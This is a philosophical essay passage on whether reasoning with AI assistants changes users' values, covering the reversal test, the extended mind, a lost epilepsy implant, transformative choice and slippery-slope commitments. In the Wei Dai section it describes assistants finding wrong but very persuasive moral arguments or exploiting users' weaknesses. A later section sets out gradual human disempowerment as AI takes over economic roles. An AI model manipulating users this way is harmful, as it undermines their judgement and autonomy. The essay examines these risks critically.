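Some people may resist extension only because it is new. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) define "status quo bias" as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their current service and 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable one. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their current service and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

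Bostrom and Ord devised a test for this bias and applied it to a safe treatment that would raise human intelligence. It goes as follows:

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would make the world worse.
2. We ask whether lowering intelligence would make it better.
3. If they think that would also make it worse, they are committed to the view that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which any small move does harm.
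4. Few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if people happened to be at one. Anyone who thinks they are should have a reason.
5. If they can't give one, we should suspect status quo bias.

There are good reasons to leave some human traits as they are. Evolution has probably brought the heart close to the best size for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings. Bostrom and Ord also consider the risk of unforeseen harm, and the view that we should benefit only people who will exist anyway. They think none of these reasons works for intelligence. Evolution, for instance, favoured whatever helped people reproduce in the Stone Age, which is not the same as what makes a modern life go well.

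Their second test, the double reversal, takes account of all these answers. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when the water was clean, so anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to welcome the therapy even without the poison.

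The same test works fairly well for AI. Suppose a lawyer loses some of her memory after an illness and makes up for it with an AI assistant that keeps track of her cases. If her memory later recovered, few people would tell her to give up the assistant, so it would probably have been useful to her before the illness too. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike gene therapy, an AI assistant can stop people from practising their skills and can have an owner who changes how it works.

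Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the reversal test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to include an optimum than a narrow one. The test is a good argument for better memory and reasoning, but it gives people little reason to welcome a change in what they care about. For example, a father who is asked whether he should care more or less about his children, compared with strangers, may well think that both would be worse. But he judges both changes by the values he has now, which will usually look best by their own standard.

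### A notebook that belongs to the mind

Another argument is that people who reason with AI would still be doing their own thinking, because a trusted aid can already be part of it. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also hears about it, but she remembers the address and goes there. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

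Clark and Chalmers think only some tools are part of their users' minds. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get information from it, and automatically accepts what he reads there. Each entry is also there because he once consciously accepted it, though they are less sure that this feature is necessary.

A chat assistant on a phone can easily have the first two features. The third is more worrying, because automatically accepting an assistant's answers is what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it, while most of what an assistant produces is new to its user. By these standards, it would be much more plausible to count an assistant as part of Nora's mind if it stored her own notes and promises than if it told her what to think about pigs.

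Some philosophers deny that even Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Popple (2026) argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that human memory reconstructs and regulates information, whereas a notebook only stores it. Clark and Chalmers can reply that such differences are superficial if the information guides Otto's actions in the same way a memory would. But the differences may matter for values. Inga's memory of deciding to cut off her brother may soften as she comes to see his side, but a written entry stays the same until somebody edits it.

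Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook reminds him to visit a lonely friend every Sunday and somebody tears out the page, Otto stops visiting, although nothing in his brain has changed. A company that updates an assistant could do something similar to millions of people overnight. So anyone who accepts the extended mind as a reason to think with machines should also want strict limits on who may alter those machines.

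### The patient who lost her implant

An Australian trial that began in 2010 shows how much it can matter who controls a brain implant. The company NeuroVista had developed one that warned people with severe epilepsy when a seizure was likely. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues later interviewed six of the patients. One woman, known as Patient 6, had lived with unpredictable seizures for most of her life. The warnings let her take medicine in time, and she became confident enough to do things she had avoided. She came to feel that the device was part of her.

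Then the company ran out of money. She tried to keep the implant, but surgeons removed it. She grieved for it and felt that she had lost part of herself.

Her basic values may hardly have changed. She presumably wanted safety and independence both before and after the operation, and the implant helped her to have them. She also approved of what it had done to her. She was harmed when she lost the implant, and agreeing to the operation had not protected her from that.

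This is one person's account, and another patient in the trial found living with the device distressing. The implant warned of seizures and did not offer opinions, so the case is not evidence that AI changes what people care about. But it does give people a reason to ask, before they depend on an assistant, what happens if the company behind it shuts down or withdraws it.

### What enhancement may cost

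The philosopher Michael Sandel worries about the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection*, he argues that parents who design their children lose what he calls "openness to the unbidden", a willingness to welcome what they did not choose. He also thinks people share their good fortune partly because they see their talents as luck. If they had chosen those talents, they might feel they owed less to people who were worse off.

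Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel's argument may pass the reversal test. He thinks ambitious parents already control their children too much, so he doesn't have to claim that the present amount of control is best.

Sandel was writing mainly about genetic engineering, and an adult who chooses an assistant is not designing anyone else. The closest parallel with AI is a person whose assistant filters out whatever she finds boring or disagreeable, including other people's objections. But an assistant could also show Nora arguments she never asked for, which would make her more open to the unbidden. Sandel's worry therefore counts against only some uses of AI.

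Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human abilities. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and later work, he argued that much of what people value depends on human limits and on sharing them with others. For example, a marathon means something to a runner because it is hard for a human body. Someone who could run it in ten minutes might have no reason to enter. Similarly, a person who thought a thousand times faster than her friends might no longer enjoy talking to them.

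Bostrom and Ord reply to worries about radical change that children's minds change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison helps only partly, because children grow into a kind of life that adults already know and can roughly describe, whereas nobody has yet lived as a radically enhanced person. Agar's objection doesn't apply to most uses of AI today, because someone who checks a contract with a chat assistant still thinks at an ordinary human speed.

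### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Their friends have all done it and say that life is far better, but that no human could understand why. Paul argues that a person can't make this choice in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for her, because she can't know what being a vampire is like until she is one. The change would also alter what she cares about, so her friends' enthusiasm may only show that vampires like being vampires. Paul thinks the same is true of real choices such as having a child.

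The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that people can still use probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how good a new life would be can assign probabilities to how good it might be, as she would for an investment. Other people's reports can help her choose those probabilities.

This deals with ignorance but not with the change in values. Suppose that living in constant partnership with an AI would be worth −5 by a woman's present values and +10 by the values she would have afterwards, and that staying as she is counts as 0. If she gives her later values a weight of w and her present values the rest, she should accept when

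−5(1 − w) + 10w > 0,

which means when w is more than one third. Pettigrew has defended weighing past, present and future selves in roughly this way, but the calculation doesn't tell her what weight to use. If she considers only later approval, she will accept. If she insists on prior acceptance, she will refuse.

Someone deciding whether to extend her reasoning with AI can usually try it for a month and stop, unlike someone who becomes a vampire in Paul's thought experiment. That is a good answer to Paul as long as the month doesn't change how she judges the result. To guard against this, she could write down in advance what would count as a failure, such as seeing less of her friends.

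### Values outside their usual range

Even a person who wants to keep her values may find that they give no clear guidance in new circumstances. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in 2018 by comparing people with image-recognition programs. A program trained on ordinary photographs can fail badly on one that is unusual or subtly altered to fool it. Wei Dai argued that human values also developed in a narrow range of situations and may fail outside it.

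He imagined someone whose computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. Switching the game off may be wrong, but perhaps it is all right if the player saves the game first, even if she never intends to restart it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Human feelings about killing developed among creatures that nobody could save or copy, so there is little reason to trust them here. Refusing to switch anything off isn't a safe answer either, because it could use enormous resources that might do more good in other ways.

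Wei Dai feared that AI would bring such situations faster than people could learn to handle them, even if it was trying to help. An assistant that searches thousands of options for the one its user likes best may find something, such as an extremely addictive game, that exploits a weakness in the user. If the user asks for moral arguments, it may find one that is wrong but very persuasive. Dai also thought deliberate manipulation would be easier to automate than protection against it. A developer can easily measure whether a person has accepted a claim, but not whether the conversation informed or manipulated her.

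People have some protection because they can reason about unfamiliar cases as well as react to them. Reasoning can correct a feeling that doesn't fit the situation, and a feeling can stop bad reasoning, such as a theory of society that implies a whole class of people must die. Wei Dai accepted that the two can check each other. But they can also fail together, especially when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and he doubted that the check would withstand a machine searching hard for ways around it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, which makes his doubt more reasonable.

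New technology would create strange moral problems even if nobody used AI to think about them, and people would then face those problems with less help. So Wei Dai's argument doesn't show that people should reason without AI. It better supports slowing down on questions unlike any a person has faced before, and distrusting unusually convincing arguments for terrible conclusions.

### Keeping values but losing influence

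People could also keep their values but lose the power to act on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to pay attention to what people want.

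This can happen without any machine rebelling or deceiving anyone. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry automates its decisions because the software is faster. Each change may be sensible by itself. But a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies could come to resemble one funded by oil, which can often ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. The changes can also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power find it harder to influence politics.

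One reply is that people would still own the companies and vote in elections, and that AI could help them notice the problem and organise against it. Earlier machines also created new work for people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that ownership and voting depend on institutions, which might stop protecting either once people were no longer useful. Nobody knows how far this will go, and the paper argues from incentives rather than measuring the effect. But it does show that even all four tests together leave out people's influence, since Nora could keep all her values by any standard and still have no say in how anyone treats pigs.

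### Gandhi and the pills

Values and influence can both disappear through steps that each look reasonable. The best-known example is in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them after taking it. The next offer is $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

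Suppose that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 points less reluctant than he is now, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has 95 points of reluctance and is comfortable with 90, so he takes five more. After 20 rounds of this, he has $100 million and no reluctance left. As the commenter scmbradley pointed out, the story works only if each pill removes one percentage point. If each removed 1 per cent of what was left, Gandhi would still have more than a third of his reluctance after 100 pills.

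Each change passes the test of prior acceptance if we compare each Gandhi only with the one just before him, but the changes as a whole fail it, because the first Gandhi would have refused to become a murderer at any price. So people who want to know whether they are drifting should compare themselves with a record of where they started, and not just with who they were last month.

The disaster also depends on each Gandhi failing to look far enough ahead. Suppose each one can predict what all the later ones will do. A Gandhi with 5 points left would be willing to lose them all. One with 6 points left knows that a single pill would turn him into the man with 5, who would go on to 0. He refuses, because losing 6 points is too much. A Gandhi with 11 points can then safely take pills until he reaches 6, but one with 12 has to refuse, because he would end up 6 points lower. By the same reasoning,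 a Gandhi at any multiple of 6 refuses the next pill. The highest multiple below 100 is 96, so the original Gandhi takes four pills, earns $4 million and keeps nearly all his principles.

Real people can't reason backwards from the end like this, because they don't know how many more choices they will face or how each one will affect them. Alexander therefore recommends committing in advance. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls a limit like this a Schelling fence. It may be arbitrary, but it works if everyone involved treats it as special.

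A commitment of this kind is most reliable when someone else enforces it, because Gandhi at 95 would like to move the fence to 90. The enforcer's values must also stay the same. If Gandhi's friend is taking the pills too, or if everyone Nora trusts uses the same AI assistant as she does, the enforcers' values may drift along with those of the person who made the commitment.

Commitments can also block improvements. John Newton captained slave ships in the 1750s and campaigned against the slave trade in the 1780s. If he had bound himself as a young man to the views he held then, he would have kept his values stable and remained a slave trader. Most people would do better to commit to reviewing their values than to keeping them fixed. Nora could write down what she cares about and go through the changes each year with a friend who uses a different assistant, or none. She could also promise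 to wait a few months before acting irreversibly on a new conviction.

It may be hard to say where a series of changes to someone's values went wrong. In *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagines improving his own values in stages. He becomes more concerned for other people, then for animals, then for all living things, and finally for everything, including rocks. His last version wants to destroy all life to protect the objects that life damages. Nobody has paid or deceived him, and each version wanted to become the next.

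In a joking reply, a reader imagines telling an AI that this is a mistake. The AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what rule forbids it. He admits that he isn't intelligent enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks him for a rule to determine which upgrades are safe. The reply is a fair objection to anyone who expects to write the rules in advance. But Armstrong can still reject the final result without knowing which step to blame, just as someone who gets an absurd answer from a long calculation knows it contains a mistake before finding it.

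### Assistants that answer and assistants that ask

The way an assistant discusses moral questions may make some changes in a user's values more likely than others. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would apply the user's own principles. A user might tell it that she wants to avoid causing animals pain and to keep her carbon emissions low. It would then compare farms and tell her what to buy, without forgetting a principle or getting tired.

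Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that once the user has chosen her principles, the machine does the moral thinking and she only has to follow its advice. They proposed an assistant modelled on Socrates, which would ask for her reasons, correct factual errors and point out contradictions, but leave the decision to her.

Giubilini and Savulescu's design is better at keeping values stable. It suits people who know what they care about but lack the time or information to act on it, as is probably usual in a supermarket. But it would also help people act on bad principles. For example, in January it would have found Nora the cheapest pork. Lara and Deckers's assistant is more likely to change her values, and more likely to do so by a process she can accept. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people spotted more bad arguments when an AI asked questions than when it gave explanations,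 although the experiment tested logic rather than morality.

Questions aren't neutral either. An assistant that asked Nora about the lives of pigs at every meal, and never about the farmers who raise them, could steer her without stating an opinion. She would also find this harder to notice than a bad recommendation, which at least gives her a claim to dispute.

Some people already delegate moral questions on purpose. In *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh compares this to taking a car to a mechanic. He relies on people who share his general outlook and know more than he does about topics such as diet or fair trade, and he occasionally checks that he agrees with their reasoning. He expects that about nine times out of ten, they will decide at least as well as he would in ideal circumstances.

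Ó hÉigeartaigh is more cautious about machines, even ones that might be right 99.99 per cent of the time, because their rare mistakes can be much stranger. In one incident, two simple pricing programs responded to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million. A human adviser who is wrong once in 10 decisions makes 1,000 times as many mistakes as a machine that is wrong once in 10,000, so the machine would do less harm overall unless its average mistake was more than 1,000 times as bad. That is very unlikely when choosing which eggs to buy, but quite possible when allocating medical treatment or choosing military targets. His way of checking advisers also works less well as a machine's reasoning becomes harder to follow.

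An assistant could combine the two designs. It could tell Nora which farm treats its pigs best, since she can check the answer, and ask her how much the pigs' treatment should matter compared with the price. It could also keep a dated list of the principles she has given it and show her the old version whenever she wants to change one.
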